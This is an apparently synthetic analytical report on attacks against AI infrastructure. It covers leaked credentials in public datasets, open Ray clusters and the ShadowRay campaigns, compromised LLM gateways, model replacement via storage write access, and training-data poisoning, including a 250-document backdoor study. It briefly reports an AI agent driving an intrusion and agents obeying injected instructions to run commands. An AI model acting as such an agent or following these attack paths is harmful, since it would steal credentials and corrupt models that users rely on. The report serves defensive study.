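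Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-39987 update* that the same firm's honeypots recorded 662 events from addresses in ten countries from 11 to 14 April. Intruders most often printed the environment variables, and one search matched names such as OpenAI and Anthropic and words like "key" and "token". One intruder spent more than three hours on the machine. After repeatedly failing to set up a remote connection, the intruder took a database address and password from the environment variables, logged in to a decoy database and listed its tables. Another used a stolen password to copy everything in a second database.

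Clark describes intruders reading these databases but not changing them. The stolen login might also have let them make changes, because many applications use the same login for reading and writing data.

In May 2026 Sysdig recorded an intruder who went much further. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, traces the route:

1. The intruder entered a marimo notebook through the same bug and found two cloud credentials on its machine.
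2. With those credentials, the intruder fetched a login key from AWS Secrets Manager, a service in which customers store passwords and keys.
3. The key opened a gateway machine to the internal network.
4. A password saved on the gateway machine opened an internal database, and the intruder copied its contents.

The first and last timestamps are 69 minutes apart, though Clark's summary says the attack took under an hour. The work on the gateway machine took less than two minutes.

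Clark concludes that a language model chose the commands during this last phase. The intruder guessed at table names, kept the output short, and left a planning note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do." Clark concedes that a well-written script could show any one of these signs, but argues that the combination points to an AI agent. The conclusion is plausible, though it rests on one recording, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting intrusions. Clark reports that the intruder copied the data but does not report any changes to it.

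Attackers can also use stolen cloud keys within minutes. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports a small five-day honeypot study in which the researcher placed decoy AWS keys in web-readable files on a server set up to look like AI infrastructure. In six cases, someone used a key about 30 to 105 seconds after it was first read, and in a seventh, after 37 minutes. Amazon's activity log typically takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver an event, so an owner who relies on it would learn of the theft only after the thief had tried the key.

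One thief in that study spent six minutes checking what a key could do, first confirming that it worked and then trying storage, email and text notifications in turn. CyberDesserts links these services to common ways of making money, such as spam and ransom. The keys were in files that any visitor to the website could fetch, so the study measures how fast thieves use keys but not how they behave inside a notebook.

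None of these accounts describes an intruder altering training data or a model to change the model's answers. This is limited evidence that such tampering is rare, because most decoys offer little beyond processing power and fake keys, and someone who wants to corrupt a particular company's model has no reason to attack an anonymous server. The records do show that intruders look for credentials first and try to use them elsewhere.

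### Live credentials in public training data

People also leak credentials through the datasets themselves. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face by Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials. The search covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

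Truffle's software looked for credentials in the files, and the team then checked which ones the relevant services still accepted. This check makes the count stronger than Zukas's tally, which relied on file types. To judge how much some of the credentials mattered, the team requested only metadata, such as the size of a database or the settings of a bucket. It did not read database rows, list or download files, or change anything.

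Many of the credentials were worth little. Of the 8,594 working database logins, a large share seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median database on MongoDB, a popular system, held just 2.8 MB. Others gave their holders the power to change software, models or data that other people use:

| Permission | Live tokens | What the holder could change |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub: upload images | 318 | Packaged software that others download and run |
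| Hugging Face: write | 237 | Models and datasets that the token's owner can edit |
| GitHub: full write access to repositories | 223 | Source code |
| GitHub: edit workflows | 130 | Automated steps that build and test software |
| GitHub: administer an organisation | 112 | The organisation's settings and membership |
| GitHub: publish packages | 110 | Software packages that others install |
| Hugging Face: administer an organisation | 70 | The organisation's settings and membership |

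The rows overlap because one token can have several permissions. The GitHub figures come from 349 tokens. Ayrey also checked for tokens that could publish to npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, and found none that worked.

The 237 Hugging Face tokens are the most relevant to tampering. A stranger with one could replace a model under its owner's name, and users would download the altered copy from the usual page. These tokens make up about 0.1% of the 221,303 total, so the total is a poor guide to how many models strangers could alter.

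The count of cloud keys is larger but harder to interpret. Truffle found 8,557 working keys for Google service accounts across 3,811 projects. Of these, 1,926 were administrator keys with database access for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, and one had the Owner role. Amazon accepted 3,343 AWS keys, and 907 of those could list buckets. Truffle didn't test whether the AWS keys could write to the buckets, which would have meant changing someone else's files.

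Some of those buckets held 51.7 TB behind settings that block public access, but those settings don't stop someone with a valid key.

Public datasets contain text from many sources, and the owner of a leaked key may never have worked on AI, so the scan doesn't measure how careless AI teams are. In one case, someone at a Brazilian lending company pasted code with an AWS key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the scan found about 18 copies. The company can't realistically delete them all, so it has to cancel the key.

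Old support tickets could leak credentials in the same way. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into their messages. The fictional firm's data scientist removes names and card numbers from the tickets but doesn't look for keys. If the firm published the cleaned tickets, it would publish those credentials too.

### How often notebooks have more access than they need

How far an intruder can get beyond a notebook depends largely on the permissions of the notebook's role. The most widely quoted figures come from the *Cloud AI Risk Report* by Tenable (2025), a security firm that sells tools for finding excessive permissions. Tenable found that 77% of organisations that had set up notebooks in Google's Vertex AI had at least one that used the default Compute Engine service account, which Tenable considers overprivileged.

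ITPro's *AI is putting your cloud workloads at risk* explains that when a developer creates a Vertex AI notebook, Google creates a virtual machine behind the scenes on Compute Engine, its service for renting such machines. The notebook inherits that machine's default account. Tenable compares this to Jenga because providers build services on top of one another, and risky defaults in one service carry over to the services built on it. A developer may check the notebook's settings carefully but overlook the machine's.

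A default account that many machines share poses the same danger as one broad role attached to all of them, and it can be in use without anyone having chosen it.

Tenable found that 91% of organisations using Amazon SageMaker had at least one notebook machine with root access switched on, which is Amazon's default. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) gives the unrounded figure as 90.5%.

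Root access lets a user, or an intruder with that user's access, change system files on the notebook machine, but it doesn't add permissions to the machine's role. An intruder with root access and a narrow role controls the whole machine but can't reach the weights bucket. A broad role might let an intruder replace the model even from an ordinary account. The Google finding is therefore the more worrying of the two for tampering with stored models.

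Amazon Bedrock is a service for using and customising AI models. Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* states that 14% of organisations using Bedrock did not explicitly block public access to at least one training bucket, and that 5% had at least one overly permissive bucket.

The buckets behind the 14% lack a safeguard against a future mistake, but they are not necessarily public. The 5% is closer to a count of real exposure, although a bucket can be overly permissive towards a company's own staff and programs without being open to strangers.

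Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* (2025) describes the sample as live systems on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, with data collected over two years. It doesn't state how many organisations were included or how Tenable chose them. If most of them used Tenable's products, they may differ from cloud customers in general.

The percentages also apply only to organisations that use each service. A quarter of the AWS users in the data had set up SageMaker, and a fifth of the Google Cloud users had set up Vertex AI notebooks, so the root setting affected about 23% of all the AWS users and the default-account problem about 15% of all the Google Cloud users. Tenable counts an organisation if even one notebook has the setting, so a company with 300 notebooks is much more likely to be counted than a company with two. The share of notebooks with these settings could therefore be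 far lower than 91% or 77%.

Tenable does compare AI systems with others on one point, unrepaired vulnerabilities. It found at least one critical vulnerability that hadn't been repaired in 70% of cloud workloads with AI software, compared with 50% of those without it. A workload is, roughly, a machine or packaged program that runs in the cloud. A critical flaw in curl, a common tool for transferring files, remained unrepaired in 30% of AI workloads more than a year after its disclosure. These findings suggest that AI teams are slower to install updates, or that their machines have more software to update, but they don't show that AI teams misconfigure their clouds more often.

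Tenable's later *Cloud Security Risk Report* includes the same 77%, 70% and 50% figures, according to *Cloud AI workloads exposing enterprises to risk* (Bushell-Embling, 2025). Identical figures published a few months apart probably come from the same data, so they shouldn't count as a second finding.

### From stolen credentials to a replaced model

IBM's X-Force Red team has shown what intruders can do with this access, in scenarios that all depend on valid credentials. Hawkins lists unauthenticated access as one way to get those credentials, so an intruder could get them from an open notebook server, but none of his scenarios starts that way.

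| What the attacker had | What it allowed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| A data scientist's Azure login | Reading a notebook that contained an MLflow login | Copies of the models in MLflow |
| A code repository token from a shared folder | Changing the code that a training machine runs | Control of a SageMaker machine |
| AWS keys from a public GitHub account | Full control of SageMaker | Root access to a notebook machine |
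| Stolen AWS keys | Reading SageMaker; reading and writing storage | A replaced model and control of its serving machine |
| An Azure access token from phishing | Acting as the data scientist | A replaced model and control of its serving machine |

In the second path, the attacker finds a repository that contains training code and adds commands to one of its files. This doesn't require access to the notebook or the cloud account. Many teams have automated systems that fetch the latest code and run it, so the training environment eventually runs the attacker's version. The attacker can then collect the credentials in the machine's environment variables.

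The third path uses a SageMaker feature that runs a script whenever a notebook machine starts. An attacker with full control of SageMaker stops the machine, attaches a script and restarts it. The script runs as root and opens a connection that lets the attacker run commands. A strong password and a closed firewall don't prevent this, because the attacker never uses the notebook's web page.

Replacing a model on SageMaker takes a few steps, and the permissions do different work in each:

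1. Read access to SageMaker lets the attacker list the models and find out where their files are stored.
2. Read access to storage lets the attacker download a model and look for a pickle file in it.
3. Write access to storage lets the attacker upload an altered version to the same location.
4. When someone deploys the model, the serving machine loads the altered file and runs the attacker's code.

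Read-only access to SageMaker is enough because the attacker never changes the model's entry there. An administrator checking who can edit models in SageMaker would not find this attacker.

Hawkins lists the minimum permissions as two AWS managed policies, one granting read-only access to SageMaker and the other full access to S3. The real minimum is probably smaller. An attacker who can write to the model's bucket doesn't need access to any others, and one who already knows the file's location doesn't need access to SageMaker. A notebook might easily reveal that location, since data scientists often load models from storage by name.

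An intruder could get everything on this list through the ticket firm's notebook if its role could read SageMaker and write to the weights bucket. The intruder would enter through the open page, fetch the role's credentials from the metadata service, and then follow the same steps as IBM's team. The team has written a tool that automates much of this, so someone with a similar tool would need credentials more than expertise.

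Azure ML, Microsoft's machine-learning service, has the same weak point. In the Azure scenario, the attacker tricked a data scientist into approving a login, which yielded an access token. The attacker used the token to list the workspaces, download a model and upload an altered copy to the service's underlying storage. Once someone deployed the altered model, the attacker controlled the machine serving it and could read what customers sent or change what it sent back.

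## GPU clusters and model servers that accept commands from anyone

A GPU cluster can give an intruder control of hundreds of machines, compared with one for a notebook. Engineers normally use a cluster by sending it code over the network. If its job API is open to the internet and doesn't check who is calling, a stranger can send it code just as the support-ticket firm's engineers do.

### How a cluster runs a job

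The best-documented case is Ray, software that companies use to train, tune and serve models across many machines. Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, citing Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray.

If the ticket firm fine-tuned its model on Ray, the job would go like this:

1. An engineer sends a command to the job API, usually one that starts a training program. The API shares a network address with Ray's dashboard, a web page for following jobs.
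2. Ray runs the command on one of the cluster's machines.
3. The training program divides its work into tasks and states what each one needs, such as one GPU.
4. Ray's scheduler places each task on a machine with enough free capacity.
5. The dashboard shows the job's output and errors, and keeps a history of earlier jobs.

Ray accepts any command sent to its job API, so anyone who can reach an open API can run code without exploiting a bug, just as they could on an open notebook server.

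A job submitted by a stranger runs with the cluster's own access. It can read any shared folder attached to the machines, and change the files there if the cluster can. It can also request the credentials of the cluster's role from the metadata service. Restricting that role helps less than it would on a notebook machine, because a notebook can work without access to the weights bucket, while a training job has to save the finished model somewhere. Even a carefully limited role will therefore often let an intruder overwrite the model.

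According to its documentation, Ray doesn't isolate jobs that share a cluster or control what each developer does on it. A stranger's job could therefore run alongside a firm's training job and interfere with it.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

In late 2023 Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, which fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. The fifth was that the job API ran jobs for anyone who could connect. Anyscale left it alone because it considered this behaviour intentional. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws.

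Oligo found that attackers were already exploiting this weakness and named the campaign ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public record of attack campaigns, dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. The entry compiles security researchers' reports, so it doesn't independently confirm Oligo's findings.

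Oligo found much of its evidence in Ray's job history, which still contained the attackers' commands. The oldest, from 5 September 2023, opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker type commands on it. The first cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Attackers also copied password hashes (scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack) and downloaded a program for gaining root access. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

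Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in hundreds of clusters. It estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have taken over were worth almost a billion dollars. The estimate uses rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for a single machine on AWS. It is a poor measure of what the attackers earned or the victims lost.

The clusters also exposed many credentials, including database passwords, login keys for other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some were Hugging Face tokens that, like the write tokens in public datasets, let their holder add models to an account or overwrite existing ones. Oligo doesn't report that anyone used them to replace a model.

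### ShadowRay 2.0

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign through the same open job API. They work at Oligo, which spotted the activity in early November 2025 and thinks it may have begun in September 2024. These were different attackers, and they made much more use of Ray itself:

1. They sent a harmless test job to Ray addresses across the internet. Any cluster that ran it contacted a server they were watching, which told them where to return.
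2. They submitted a job that counted the cluster's processors and GPUs.
3. They used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every working machine in the cluster.
4. The program installed a miner and checked for a new version every 15 minutes.
5. They used the captured clusters to look for more open ones.

The third step is normally difficult because an intruder has to find a separate way into each machine, but Ray's scheduler already has access to all the machines in its cluster. When one of their jobs failed, the attackers could also read the error message in the dashboard and correct the next attempt.

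The attackers limited their miners to about 60% of a cluster's capacity, gave them the names of ordinary system programs and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. But several groups were competing for the same machines, and they often shut down the owners' programs along with each other's miners. They also stole database credentials and used some clusters for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server until it stops responding. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the attack code, because it contained the kind of explanatory comments these models add. This is plausible but hard to check.

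Closing the attackers' accounts barely slowed them down. GitLab, which hosted their files, removed their account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server was connected to a network folder holding 240 GB of source code, models and datasets from several years' work at one company. Lumelsky and Elbaz say this archive was compressed and would unpack to petabytes, but that would require a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1, so the petabyte figure is probably a mistake. They report that intruders could access the archive, but they don't report that anyone copied or changed it.

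### What the attackers did and what they could have done

| | First campaign | ShadowRay 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency | Seen | Seen |
| Stealing credentials | Password hashes taken; many others exposed | Database credentials taken; others exposed |
| Denial-of-service attacks | Not reported | Seen |
| Copying models | Possible, according to Oligo | Possible, according to Oligo |
| Altering models | Possible, according to Oligo | Not reported |

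In its account of the first campaign, Oligo says an attacker could have stolen models, made them less accurate, infected them during training, or changed the requests and replies of a model in use. All of this is credible given what a Ray job can do, but neither report describes an attacker altering a model or a dataset.

Intruders who mine cryptocurrency on a hijacked cluster have a reason to leave its models alone, because a malfunctioning model would draw attention to the cluster. But the access that let one intruder install a miner would have let another replace a checkpoint, and several groups used the same clusters in the second campaign.

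### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Anyscale holds that Ray exists to run code, so its users have to keep strangers away from it. Ray's documentation told them to enforce security outside the cluster, for example with a firewall. Anyscale therefore considers an open job API a misconfiguration. It accepted that Ray should eventually have access control, but postponed the work because it was complex and might break existing programs.

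Oligo's main objection is that the flaw's "disputed" label could keep the warning from reaching security teams. The CVE list marks an entry as disputed when someone contests it, without a ruling on who is right. Many scanners, the programs that companies use to find known flaws in their software, skip disputed entries, and OSV's database didn't include this one when Oligo checked. A security team could therefore get a clean scan result for a cluster that ran jobs for anyone, even though the flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

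Oligo also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a program that runs software across many machines, encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. Many ready-made setups on GitHub did the same. This is a stronger argument against Anyscale than the one about the label, because engineers who followed the official instructions could create the exposure that the security page warned about. Industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't known the dashboard had a job API.

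By November 2025, OSV and the main US government vulnerability database both listed the flaw, so scanners could report it. The disputed label may have hidden the danger during the first campaign, but it explains much less of the second. There was still no fixed version to install, so owners had to change the network settings or put a login in front of the dashboard.

### An attack through the developer's browser

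A developer who runs Ray on her own laptop can set it to accept connections only from the laptop itself. Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let strangers reach it even then. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, gives Anyscale's account of how this worked:

1. The developer visits a malicious web page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement, while Ray is running.
2. The attacker changes where the page's domain name leads, from the attacker's server to the developer's own machine. This is called DNS rebinding. The browser then treats Ray as part of the same website and lets the page send it requests.
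3. Ray tries to reject requests from browsers by checking a label that each program sends to identify itself. Browsers' labels normally begin with "Mozilla", but Firefox and Safari let a web page change the label.
4. Ray accepts the request as a job and runs the attacker's command.

Chrome didn't let pages change the label, so the attack didn't work there. In the other two browsers, the developer only had to open the page for the attack to work.

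The firewall doesn't stop this, because the request comes from inside the machine. A developer who followed Anyscale's original advice and kept Ray on a private network could therefore still lose control of it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* adds that attackers can reach Ray on neighbouring machines in the same way.

Nobody disputes that this was a bug in Ray. Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the label check with proper controls on requests from browsers. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Neither Saglam nor SC Media names a victim or describes what the attackers did after they got in.

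According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), the new controls still let delete requests through in Ray versions up to 2.53.0. A malicious web page, or someone on the same network, could delete jobs or shut down Ray's model-serving component, but could not run code. Such an attack would have interrupted service for the firm's customers without changing the model.

### Whether Ray now asks for a token

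Version 2.52.0 also introduced a login that uses one secret token, shared by all the cluster's machines and every program that connects to it. According to Anyscale, programs attach the token to their requests and Ray passes it between machines automatically, so developers don't have to change their code. A malicious web page can't read or guess the token.

At first, owners had to turn this on themselves. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, lists its being off by default in version 2.52.0 as a separate flaw, with a severity of 9.3. Saglam writes that upgrading is "the entire remediation" for CVE-2025-62593, which is true of the browser attack. But if the ticket firm's dashboard had been open to the internet when CISA issued its warning, and an engineer had only upgraded to 2.52.0, a stranger could no longer have got in through a developer's browser but could still have sent jobs straight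 to the cluster.

Ray has since begun turning the token on by default. According to its documentation, the change came in version 2.59 for local clusters and in version 2.61 for all clusters, including those with many machines. Saglam still described the token as optional on 19 August 2026. Ray's design document *Token Authentication* lists the default as "disabled", which holds for earlier versions. To find out whether a cluster is protected, its owner therefore has to check which version it runs and whether anyone has switched the token off. Saglam also recommends looking for old copies of Ray in places such as saved machine images and long-running notebook environments.

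If an owner turns on the login without creating a token, Ray reports an error and doesn't start, so the cluster isn't left open. On Kubernetes, the program that sets up Ray clusters can create a random token and distribute it to the machines.

Everyone who uses the cluster shares the same token, so Ray can't use it to limit one engineer to reading results while letting another submit jobs. Ray looks for the token in environment variables and in a file in the user's home directory, where intruders who break into notebooks search for credentials. If the ticket firm's data scientist submits jobs from her notebook machine, someone who breaks into that machine can probably submit them too. According to Ray's documentation, owners should still keep the cluster on a controlled network, with the token as a second layer of protection.

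### Other cluster dashboards

Attackers were using open dashboards well before Ray became popular. In 2018 intruders found a Tesla Kubernetes cluster whose dashboard had no password and used the cluster to mine cryptocurrency. The cluster also held credentials for Tesla's AWS account. In 2020 attackers ran a mining campaign through dashboards for Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes. Those dashboards were private by default, but some owners had opened them to the internet for convenience.

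GPUStack, a program for managing GPU clusters, trusted requests that appeared to come from its own machine, so attackers could get past the login. The security firm Brandefense reports that CISA now also lists this flaw as exploited.

### How many AI services are open

Most published counts of exposed servers come from Shodan and similar search engines. These search engines can show that a service is reachable, but often not whether a stranger could do anything with it.

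Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at over 200,000 in one place and over 230,000 in another, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They call this a tenfold increase, although their figures imply a much larger one. They acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, and say that only a portion are confirmed to be vulnerable or already compromised. Some later accounts report 200,000 hacked servers, which Oligo never claimed.

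*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, the company behind the count of open buckets, also found 36,769 exposed endpoints, which are addresses where an AI service responds. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before the server sends anything. The other 98% weren't necessarily open to strangers, because many programs show everyone a page and ask for a password there. Mysterium VPN has a commercial interest in alarming figures.

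Counts of exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, vary widely. In 2025 researchers at Cisco Talos found just over 1,100, most of them within ten minutes, according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025). About a fifth had models that outsiders could use. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reports a much larger count from the security firms SentinelOne and Censys. The gap is probably due more to how thoroughly each team searched than to any change in the number of servers.

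Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default, so these owners, or whoever set up the software for them, had changed the setting. Many of the 175,000 were on home connections, so the total is a poor guide to how many companies expose models in the cloud.

A smaller survey by Cybernews found 98 copies of OpenWebUI, a web page for chatting with models, that required no login. According to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*, 45 of them were already compromised, 33 had errors or conflicting settings, and 11 worked normally. The malware mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials. Of all these counts, the share of open servers already compromised, nearly half, is the best indication of the risk to an individual owner. Another 2,000 or more servers let any visitor create an account.

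### Gateways that hold many companies' keys

Many firms send requests to other companies' models through a gateway. The gateway picks a model, adds the key for the company that runs it and forwards the request. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, can hold a firm's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others at once.

In August 2026 Microsoft described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway. Its investigators are highly confident that the intruders got in through the gateway, probably by combining two flaws. One let logged-in users run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools, and the other could let someone skip the login. The developers were responsible for the flaws, but strangers could use them because the owner had put the gateway on the open internet.

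The intruders first read the gateway's environment variables, which held the model companies' keys, the gateway's master key and a database password. They installed a miner and removed traces of rival miners. They then used the database password to copy the gateway's records of models and user keys from a separate Azure database. They also added their own login key so they could return.

Microsoft reports only that the intruders copied these records, but changing them could have been worse for the customers. The records include the address where the gateway sends requests for each model, so an intruder who could edit them might redirect a firm's requests to a different model and control the answers. Microsoft recommends giving the gateway access only to the parts of the database it needs, but if administrators manage models through the gateway, it would still need to edit those records.

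In a second case Microsoft describes, intruders altered RAGFlow, an application that helps a language model answer questions from a company's documents. Whenever someone entered a key from a model company, the application sent the intruders a copy. The altered code loaded each time the service started, and the settings page kept working normally. Microsoft doesn't report any change to the application's answers, but since the intruders could rewrite part of the program without breaking it, they could probably have changed the answers too.

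In the third case, attackers bypassed the login of Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. They then created a workflow that searched the other programs on the machine for credentials and started a miner.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes similar attacks on honeypots that ran LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building AI agents. Some attackers used the same connection-testing feature to install a miner, and sent back a reply that made the test look successful. Others exploited a flaw Wiz had discovered that made LiteLLM accept any token, even a single character. One group extracted the master key from the running program's memory, which requires knowledge of LiteLLM's internals.

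Some of the honeypots still used LiteLLM's default master key, and attackers tried it. Leaving that key in place on a real server would be a misconfiguration. The attackers then asked the model for its name, apparently to find out how valuable their access was.

Wiz also reports that attackers sent AI agents instructions to run commands, and that some agents did so. It inferred this from the programs that the agents started. The prompt printed in its article is a reconstruction. Wiz sells tools that find exposed AI services, and it doesn't give a total number of attacks. Another set of honeypots, run by Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. Those attackers were looking for model servers so they could resell access to them. Reselling gives them little reason to tamper with a model, because they need it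 to keep working.

Prompt updates would close the software flaws, but an update can itself be compromised. In October 2026, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further flaws in LiteLLM and advice to patch immediately. According to Brandefense, an attack that same month led to the release of LiteLLM 1.107.0, which contained a credential-stealing program.

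### Which servers let a stranger delete or replace a model

An open server may let a stranger only use a model, or manage it too. This table shows what a stranger can do on each kind of server if they can reach its controls.

| Server | Delete or stop a model | Replace a model or change its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ray with an open job API | Yes | Yes, if the cluster can write to the model's files |
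| Ray up to 2.53.0, reached through a browser | Can stop the serving component | Not with the deletion requests alone |
| Ollama | Yes | Yes |
| Open tools for building chatbots | Can disrupt them by changing their workflows | Yes, by changing the workflow around the model |
| LiteLLM, after an intruder gains control | Can stop the gateway | Possibly, by sending requests to another model |
| TorchServe with default settings | Not without a token | Not without a token |

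*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* explains that a stranger can delete the models on an open Ollama server, make the server download others, or create a model with a system prompt they choose. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. If the ticket firm served its model from an open Ollama server, a stranger could create a version with the same name whose prompt contained a fraudulent phone number for refunds. The weights would stay the same, so the stranger wouldn't need to train anything or know how to alter a model file. The article doesn't report that attackers have done this.

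Talos found that servers without models have the same weakness, because strangers can upload models to them. An owner might consider an empty server harmless and later use a model that someone else put there.

The security firm Intruder found more than 90 copies of chatbot-building tools that were open to anyone, in government, marketing, finance and other sectors. A stranger could see a chatbot's prompts and its workflow, the series of steps it follows to answer a question. By editing either, they could change the chatbot's answers or send users' data elsewhere without altering the model.

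TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, now refuses requests without a token by default. But PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* also carries a notice that nobody actively maintains the program and that no security fixes are planned. If someone finds a way around the token, firms that still use TorchServe will have to move to a different model server.

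## What an attacker can do with write access to training data

An intruder who can write to the support-ticket firm's ticket bucket can change what the model learns without accessing the model or the machines that train it. The attack works only if the altered tickets get past the firm's cleaning code and influence training enough to change the model's replies.

### Kinds of change and their effects

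Write access can allow four kinds of change, depending on whether the intruder can only add files or can also overwrite and delete them.

| Change | Example in the ticket bucket | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples | Invented tickets with fraudulent replies | Teaches something the genuine tickets don't contain |
| Altering labels | Complaints filed under "praise" | Makes a model that sorts tickets sort them wrongly |
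| Editing text | A different phone number in genuine replies about refunds | Changes one answer and leaves the rest authentic |
| Deleting examples | No more tickets in which staff warn about a refund scam | Removes what would contradict a false answer |

A label is the correct answer that goes with an example. When a firm trains a language model to write replies, the staff member's reply serves as the label, so editing replies is much the same as altering labels. Some attacks leave the labels correct and alter only the rest of the example. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, lists several of these "clean label" attacks. A reviewer who only checked that each answer suited its question could easily miss them.

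An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, make it wrong about one subject, or plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger. The firm would probably notice general damage in its ordinary tests. It would notice an error about one subject, such as a wrong refund number, only if someone asked about that subject and checked the answer. A backdoor is harder still to find, because a tester would have to type the trigger.

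### Getting the change into the training data

An attacker has to alter training data before the training job reads it. An intruder with write access to a company's storage bucket can leave altered files there and wait for the next run. Someone who poisons data through the public web usually doesn't know when, or whether, a company will collect a particular page.

Most earlier research assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied what would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an attacker could actually insert poisoned data, and describes two ways to do it.

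The researchers' first method works on image datasets that contain only captions and the web addresses of images. Each user downloads the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a well-known dataset of this kind. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

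The other method depends on timing. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the official copies of the site, which many AI developers train on, are made by saving the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is saved, and the false text stays in that copy even after an editor corrects the live page. The team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, according to a later paper co-written by a member of the team.

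Carlini and his colleagues didn't poison any of these datasets, and they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers, who began publishing cryptographic hashes for six of the ten datasets so users can tell whether an image has changed since it was listed.

Poison that gets into the raw data can still fall out during cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of it would survive if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's web pages. They inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, so they didn't post anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the same kind of cleaning that developers of open models use:

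1. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
2. On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when the software extracted the text.
3. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language, quality and signs of junk. A further step that removed duplicates made no difference.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. Pages with genuine comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters seem to have rejected most pages for their general quality rather than for the poison.

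The ticket firm's cleaning is much narrower. It would reduce 250 identical tickets to one by dropping duplicates, but it would let through 250 tickets with different wording. An intruder who can write to the cleaned copy bypasses the cleaning entirely.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

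Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. (A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the model's weights.) They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

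Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

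With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size. Anthropic published charts that show roughly how large the effect was at the end of training:

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
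| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

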